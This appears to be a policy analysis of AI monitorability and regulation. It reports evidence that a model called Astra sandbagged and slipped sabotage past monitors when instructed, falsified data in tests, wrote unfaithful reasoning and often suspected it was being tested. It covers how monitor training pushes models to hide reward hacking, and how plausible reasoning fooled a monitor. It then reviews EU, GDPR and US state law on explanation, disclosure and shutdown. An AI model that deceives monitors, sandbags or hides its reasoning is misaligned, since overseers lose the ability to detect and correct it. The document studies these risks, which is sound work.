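When OpenAI released Astra, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought and leaving more of them empty. On several tests, the gap closed when OpenAI compared texts of the same length, but it remained on one set of health questions. Adding a patient's opinion to those questions changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support them independently of that opinion. The monitor missed the opinion's influence because this account was unfaithful.

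When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. These exercises show what Astra can do when told to, but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so tasks that require written reasoning should still expose it, though fewer tasks now require it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can complete without writing anything down may have grown about tenfold.

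OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests found the model better behaved than its predecessor. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the company's monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI was in effect accepting less transparency because it believed it had more control. But the evidence for control came from a monitor, which would also flag fewer responses if a model became harder to monitor without behaving any better.

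It is still unclear why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers more than once and so allow more reasoning between words. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take this further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain the greater control, which grew during *reinforcement learning*, training that rewards a model for good results.

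A new design doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with a version that generates text by a different process, and found the two about equally monitorable. But the new version never misbehaved on the only test of misconduct, so the comparison doesn't show whether a monitor would catch such misconduct.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the decline will continue. Models that were better at predicting text could also do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports that caution, since the link between control and monitorability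 across 12 models depended on the instruction and the test. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the models it tests before release.

### Models that suspect a test

Researchers also usually measure evaluation awareness from the chain of thought, by counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

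Later rates are often higher, though they vary widely with the test. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra wrote about being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage, Astra did so in 41.1 per cent of cases at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest.

Those tests otherwise made Astra look much safer. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

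If a model passes 3,000 tests but suspects that 50.6 per cent of them are tests, only about 1,480 count as evidence. The 3/*n* limit on its failure rate then rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 500. This loss would be modest if models always wrote down their suspicions, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI tried to account for this by excluding the simulated coding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Suspicion is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but Astra may have suspected a test without writing it down.

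A model may also suspect a test when there isn't one. Exame reports that in a November 2026 OpenAI study, six models voiced suspicion in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions examined. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test might therefore behave better in some real work too. But a model that wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

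### When training changes the reasoning

If a monitor finds that a model often writes about its plans to cheat, the developer could penalise such text in training. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor encouraged models to conceal reward hacking.

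Control and transparency conflict directly here, because a developer who uses a model's reasoning to control it may make that reasoning less informative. A developer can try to avoid this by grading only the model's answers and actions. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning.

Astra still became harder to monitor, so leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. Korbak and colleagues describe some ways training can affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model rewarded for answers that look good may start writing reasoning that looks good too. Developers may also use a monitor to find and fix tasks that allow cheating. Over many rounds of training, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

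Making a model's reasoning public could let users report problems, but it might have a similar effect, because the company might then train the reasoning to look safe to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether companies should show reasoning to users. A law requiring disclosure could let the public read more of a model's reasoning while making that reasoning less useful to auditors.

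Developers may be able to reward models for disclosing influences instead of for looking innocent. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe how an added fact, hint or pressure had affected their answer. All three of their training methods, one of which rewarded the reasoning directly, generally improved monitorability. In one case, however, the upper limit on detection performance rose by 12.45 points while the lower limit fell by 6.22, so the monitor may have become worse at detecting the influences that mattered. The tests used planted influences, so they do not show that the methods would make a model reveal misconduct it had learned to hide.

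Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if training on the reasoning made a model behave much better. To make that choice, however, the developer would need evidence of better behaviour that did not depend on the reasoning it had just trained.

### Whether explanations help the people who read them

A plausible explanation can make an overseer miss more violations. Exame describes a security simulation in which the UK institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only a record of the model's actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full chain of thought.

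OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison used or explain why the monitor got worse, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots. The institute could not easily check for this with a different monitor, because OpenAI had asked it, as a temporary condition of access, to process the full reasoning only with the company's own models. According to the institute, the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

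This result conflicts with the earlier experiments in which reading the reasoning helped monitors catch cheating. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. An overseer can check a model's explanation against its actions if they already look suspicious. But when a model performs poorly on a test, its actions may look like an honest mistake, which leaves the overseer little to check the explanation against.

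The monitor in the simulation was an AI model, and people may respond differently. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers need to measure separately how well users can predict what the system will do next and how much they trust it. If users trust the system more but can't predict it any better, the explanation has made them more confident without giving them a good reason.

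*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that trust should depend on prediction, and that people can often predict a system without understanding it. For example, heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop as they gain experience. Shen also cites research showing that people tend to start out too optimistic about automated systems and later judge them by how well they perform. He would give users clear evidence of a system's behaviour, such as its results on new kinds of cases, rather than an account of its inner workings. He also sees a further problem with explanations, which is that users must decide whether to trust them.

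Shen accepts that explanations can sometimes help people judge a system from fewer examples. His argument is also weaker for models with evaluation awareness. He treats an AI system as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, but a model that can recognise a test receives different inputs in testing and in use.

Experience also helps little when someone encounters a system only once. Unlike a pacemaker patient, who can check his pulse every day, a rejected loan applicant sees a single decision. Unless someone else has tested the system, she has only its explanation and cannot tell whether it is true.

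## What European Union law requires

In the European Union, a person refused credit by an automated system can demand an explanation, and a regulator or court can enforce the demand. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for the companies that build and use AI. Most of these duties concern records, tests and warnings rather than the reasons for a model's behaviour.

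Under the AI Act, a *provider* is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. A firm that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and a bank that scores customers with it is a deployer. Many of the Act's duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, welfare decisions and border control. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

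Separate rules apply to *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots, and they are stricter for models with *systemic risk*. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### Who owes what to whom

The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose models.

| Article | Who owes the duty, and to whom | What they owe | What it concerns |
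|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Providers of high-risk systems, to authorities | Technical documentation of the system's design, data and testing | Mostly the developer |
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems, to deployers and authorities | A system that automatically logs events while it runs | The model |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems, to deployers | Instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks | The model |
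| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the people who oversee them | A design that lets a person monitor, override and stop the system | Control |
| 50 | Providers and deployers, to the public | Notice that people are dealing with AI, and marks on AI-generated content | Whether AI is in use |
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models, to authorities, companies that build on the model, and the public | Documentation for the first two, and a public summary of the training data | Mostly the developer |
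| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Evaluations, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents | The model and control |
| 86 | Deployers of most Annex III systems, to people affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The model |

Only a few of these duties come close to requiring an explanation of why a model behaves as it does. The documentation under Article 11 must describe the system's general logic, what the designers meant it to optimise for, and why they made their main choices. Kroll wants regulators to examine these grounds, which describe what the designers intended and not necessarily what the network learned. Article 13 requires information that helps deployers explain an output, but only "where applicable". Article 86 covers individual decisions about people.

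The duties for the most capable models do not require any further investigation into the causes of a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model sometimes lies to users about whether it has finished a task. Articles 53 and 55 would require the developer to document the test, reduce any systemic risk that the lying creates, and report any serious incident the model later caused. They would not require it to find out what in the network produces the lies.

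Article 50 requires even less. Under its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that a computer can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A reader may therefore learn that an AI wrote something without learning how the AI works.

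Article 14 of the AI Act makes control depend partly on transparency. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stop it, but also to interpret its output correctly and notice when they are relying on it too much. An overseer who cannot tell a good output from a bad one can stop the system but does not know when to do so.

A recent prohibition relies less on understanding how a system works. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans systems intended to generate sexual abuse material involving children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers can use filters, train the model to refuse requests, or limit its use, and they must show that these measures work but need not explain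 how the network produces the images.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are brief, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed Code of Practice for general-purpose models and published it in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

The transparency chapter gives companies a standard form for documenting a model. Under the safety chapter, companies write a framework for managing severe risks and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The safety chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident: two days if the model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

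The Code deals more directly than the Act with models that behave differently under test. Under its safety chapter, companies should evaluate models in ways that reduce the risk of sandbagging. The chapter also lists methods for making chains of thought more transparent among several emerging safety measures. Companies may choose other measures instead, and the Code does not commit them to releasing only models whose reasoning an overseer can follow.

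By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not exempt it from Articles 53 and 55. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with these articles. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence of compliance, but the European Parliament and Council stress that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has met its duties.

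### What the Commission can do

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It sent its first requests in late August 2026. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, to evaluate the model. The Commission can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

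An interface may give only black-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider insufficient for a rigorous audit. Article 92 does not mention model weights. Its reference to other technical means seems broad enough to cover access to them, but a provider might dispute this.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access, giving misleading answers and breaching the provider's main duties.

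These powers are stronger for control than for transparency about models. The Commission can restrict a model without first establishing why it is dangerous. It can also make a company hand over everything it knows about the model, but a company that truthfully says it does not know why the model misbehaves has complied. Control is limited too, because a recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

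The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI *systems*, the products that companies build from models. With some exceptions, the Office has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to provide access to these systems and explain them, and can appoint outside auditors to help. If a company resists an investigation, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

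### When the duties apply

The Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 11 to 14. The European Parliament and Council gave as their reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
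| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by older generative systems, and the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11 to 14 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 11 to 14 for AI in the products covered by Annex I |
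| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 50 took effect on its original date, 2 August 2026, with one extension. Providers whose systems were on the market before that date have until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. The extension covers nothing else in the article, so a chatbot released in 2025 must already tell users that it is an AI, even though its text may remain unmarked until 2 December.

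It is less clear whether rejected applicants can rely on Article 86 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so under the Act's general timetable it also began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the current text, the European Commission's *Article 86*, grants the right only for decisions that rely on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A rejected applicant could argue that it is enough that Annex III already lists credit scoring. The bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The bank seems to have the better argument, because the list takes its legal effect from those rules.

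Article 86 may take longer to apply to older systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market from the date the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. Read literally, this would let a vendor launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without the private banks that use it owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

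### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR gives many people a right to an explanation. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses her personal data to make an automated decision about her. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects.

An organisation might try to avoid this right by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed much of this loophole in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

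Article 86 would also cover decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so for many automated credit refusals the GDPR will remain the main source of that right even after 2027.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading judgment on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

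An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to explain a customer's score properly. The agency provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, accepted this, so the customer went back to court. An expert appointed by the new court thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it gave each fact about the customer, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check this information.

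The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and show her which of her data the agency used. The Court suggested that an agency might do this by telling a person how much different data would have changed the result. It also held that the complexity of a calculation does not excuse a company from explaining its decision.

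The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation counts as an explanation. The right exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision. Because of what Burrell describes as opacity from lack of expertise, most people cannot work out from a long formula which fact counted against them, so receiving one would not help them do either.

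Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case. The COMPAS vendor, by contrast, was able to keep its method secret.

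The judgment entitles the customer to a true explanation, but the Court did not adopt the expert's proposal for letting her check it against other people's scores. If an agency gives a simple, plausible and false reason, she may not notice. In this case she had grounds for suspicion, because a very good score did not fit a refusal. Someone given a false explanation that fit the result would probably need a regulator or court to examine the agency's records.

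### Explaining a credit score

A small made-up example shows what the duty involves. Suppose a phone company accepts customers who score at least 500 points, and a credit agency calculates the score as follows:

score = 400 + 4 × income in thousands of euros + 10 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

An applicant earns €30,000, has lived at her address for two years and has one missed payment on her record:

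score = 400 + 120 + 20 − 60 = 480

She falls 20 points short. The agency could tell her that it used her income, time at her address and payment record, and that without the missed payment she would have scored 540 and got the contract. An income of €35,000, or two more years at the same address, would also have brought her to 500.

This is enough to help her decide what to do. If she never missed a payment, she knows which record to challenge. If she did miss one, she may still object that a single late bill should not outweigh her income. The statement that Dun & Bradstreet sent its customer would not have helped her with this, because she could not work out which facts lowered her score from knowing that they were weighted equally.

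If the score used only three facts, a person could understand the formula by reading it. A commercial score may use dozens, with different points for different ranges and combinations. The agency can still find out what would have changed the result by altering one fact at a time and running the program again. This works even if the program is a neural network that nobody understands, because it requires only black-box access. The law therefore requires something much easier than interpretability, at least when a model has a short and fixed list of inputs.

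### Explaining a language model's decision

The judgment's reasoning would also seem to apply if the phone company gave a large language model the applicant's form, bank statements and emails to customer service, and automatically followed its recommendation to accept or refuse her. The judgment did not concern a language model, but the company would still be using her personal data to make an automated decision.

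The company could easily list the documents it gave the model, but finding out which parts of them affected the decision would be harder. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the company would have to run the model many times on each version of her file. If the model refused her in 70 of 100 runs with the missed payment in her file and in 20 of 100 without it, the company could truthfully tell her that the missed payment made a refusal much more likely, but not that she would certainly have been accepted without it.

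The number of possible tests also grows quickly. If a file has 20 relevant facts, testing the removal of each one 100 times would take 2,000 runs. But facts can matter in combination, and there are more than a million ways to leave out some of the 20. Rewording an email might change the result too, even if its facts stayed the same.

The company might prefer to ask the model for its reasons, which takes one run and produces a clear paragraph. But that paragraph may not meet the requirement to explain what was "actually applied". In the experiments with planted hints, models often left out of their stated reasoning what had influenced the answer. A company that passed on such an account without checking it could give the customer a clear explanation of a procedure the model never followed.

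A safer design would use the model only to extract facts from the documents and would calculate the score with a simple published rule. The applicant could then see that the model had recorded two missed payments when she had missed only one. This is close to Rudin's advice to avoid opaque models where the stakes are high. The duty to explain would in practice limit what the company could let a language model decide, so a transparency rule would serve partly as a control.

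The duty covers a small part of what general-purpose models do. It gives no one a right to know why a chatbot invented a legal case, why a coding agent deleted a database or why a model passed its safety tests. The questions that worry Amodei mostly fall under Articles 53 and 55, which require documentation and tests.

### Disclosure to authorities or to the public

Much of the information the AI Act requires goes only to authorities. They can request the technical documentation of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and the AI Office receives incident reports for models with systemic risk. The public gets notices about AI use, training-data summaries and a database of high-risk systems. Signatories of the Code publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

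This weakens scrutiny by people outside the regulator. A university researcher who suspects that a developer's tests missed a fault may be unable to read the full test report, and a journalist cannot easily tell whether the AI Office overlooked a warning in a company's files. The Omnibus reduced public information slightly further. Providers that consider an Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons in the public database. Authorities can ask for the full assessment.

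The main reply is that authorities can obtain more in confidence than companies could safely publish. A full account of how a model fails could help people misuse it, and detailed designs could help competitors copy it. Cofone's proposal to reserve sensitive material for regulators and auditors rests on the same reasoning. Authorities can also act on what they learn, whereas a researcher who discovers a breach can only publicise it or complain to an authority.

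That reply depends on the authorities having enough skilled staff to read what they receive. The European Parliament and Council call on the Commission to give the AI Office sufficient permanent staff with technical expertise, but do not say how many. They require the Office to publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, with the company's name and any penalty. Outsiders will be able to see how it ruled in the cases it pursued, but will have much less evidence about cases it never opened.

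## What American and Chinese rules require

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require a shutdown mechanism. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. China goes further than disclosure by generally requiring companies to get the state's approval before they offer a chatbot to the public.

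### Why disclosure passed and shutdown did not

The shutdown duty, or "kill switch", was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington research institute CSIS. The duty covered copies of a model as well as the original. Much of the industry opposed the bill, which also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a kill switch.

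In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether models were used in high-risk settings. But SB 53 also selects models by the amount of computation used to train them, so this objection cannot fully explain why he signed it and vetoed SB 1047. The bills differ more in how much they required of companies.

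After the veto, Newsom commissioned advice from a group of academics and policy experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and the science of testing AI is immature, so legislators have little evidence for choosing which safeguards to require. Companies know more, but publish little about their safety practices and pre-release tests.

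Bommasani and colleagues therefore want the law to produce evidence. Companies would disclose more, employees could report dangers without losing their jobs, outside experts would check the companies' claims, and a public body would collect reports of harm after release. Existing regulators could act on some of this information, and legislators could use it to write better rules later.

The findings at the start of SB 53 repeat much of this reasoning, but the law leaves out part of the verification. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Under both laws, a large developer only has to state how much outside evaluators were involved.

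Waiting for evidence is sensible if early failures are small enough to learn from. But Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that some harms could be irreversible, and an incident report cannot prevent the incident it describes. SB 53's findings acknowledge this limit, stating that safety will "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

Disclosure was also easier for companies to accept. As SB 53 notes, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a duty to publish one changed little for them. A shutdown duty could have interrupted a product that earned them money. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on legal liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

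This history is much stronger evidence about political support than about which problem is harder to solve. California dropped the shutdown duty because too few influential people wanted it, without anyone having to show that engineers could not comply.

### Three similar laws

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have largely followed it. The table compares the text of California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

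All three define a *frontier developer* as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
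| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same | The same |
| **Published safety framework** | Large developers, with a yearly review | The same | The same, from 2028 |
| **Report on each new model** | All; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | The same | The same, with summaries that a computer can read |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
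| **Risks from internal use** | Large developers send the state summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | The same as New York |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes, for staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | None in the Act | Yes, for the same staff |
| **Independent audit** | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028, for large developers |
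| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will evade oversight. Most of these topics concern the company, and none of the laws requires a developer to find out why its model behaves as it does.

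The report on each model can contain very little information. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A customer could find most of this on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but they do not have to publish the tests.

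The laws define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

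The definition of a *critical safety incident* is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and copies another company's customer records, hurting nobody and causing far less than $1 billion in damage. On a plain reading, the developer would have to report this only if the model had deceived it to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

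The public will learn even less about incidents than the state does. All three laws exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. Officials will instead publish yearly reports with anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These may give the number of incidents the state reviewed without naming the companies involved.

Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger outside her own job would have to rely on a state's general whistleblower law.

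### Binding companies to their own promises

The laws do give states some control over developers, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that can give expert help with making a pathogen unless its filters block 99 per cent of requests for that help in tests. If the filters block only 95 per cent and the company releases the model anyway, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. Without such a law, the company might have faced only bad publicity.

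But the company chose the 99 per cent figure and can change it. None of the laws lets an official reject a framework as too weak. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently lower the figure to 90 per cent, release the model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2025, Rost objected that no outside body could demand a justification. These laws now require companies to publish one, but nobody has the power to reject it.

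A company can also avoid making precise promises. If its framework says only that it will apply "appropriate" filters, an attorney general will find it much harder to prove a breach. To discourage this, New York's Act requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The difference may not matter much in practice, since *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the required frameworks as identical.

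The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This helps outsiders trust what companies publish, but a false statement may be lawful if the company sincerely misunderstands its own model.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would equal about 11 days of that company's revenue. Several violations could cost more, and most companies would want to avoid a public lawsuit over catastrophic risk. Still, a company that expected a new model to earn billions would not delay it because of the fine alone.

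Smaller frontier developers may escape these penalties. They must publish the basic report on each model and report critical incidents, but the main penalty clause in each law names only large frontier developers.

### Whether a state can stop a model

California's law gives no official the power to stop a model. The attorney general can seek a financial penalty, and the law provides for court orders only to protect whistleblowers.

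New York and Illinois come slightly closer to requiring a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current *disclosure statement* on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the law. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, along with any other information the state requires. Neither law allows officials to refuse a properly completed statement because the model is dangerous.

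The specific fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. A company just above the $500 million threshold that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, or about six hours' revenue, plus its unpaid share of the costs. Officials might use their general powers to ask a court to enforce the ban, but neither clause mentions an order to shut a model down. The ban also serves disclosure, since a company only has to identify itself before it may operate.

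New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred some releases outright, according to the Carnegie Endowment. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the text with one modelled on California's and removed the ban.

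Hochul's criticism has some merit. A ban on unreasonably dangerous releases leaves a company guessing what a court will consider unreasonable, and the experiments with sandbagging models showed that examiners struggle to establish how dangerous a model is. A regulator with the power to block a release would face the same difficulty. It would need better information about models than these laws provide to use that power well.

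The amendments also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general read companies' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. However, the final law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules requiring further disclosure, including that companies send it their frameworks. New York could therefore extend transparency without returning to the legislature.

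### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, a check that California and New York had removed. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a first, with no equivalent in the California and New York laws.

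From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties concerning its framework and reports, describe any material departures and the developer's reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out its safety procedures.

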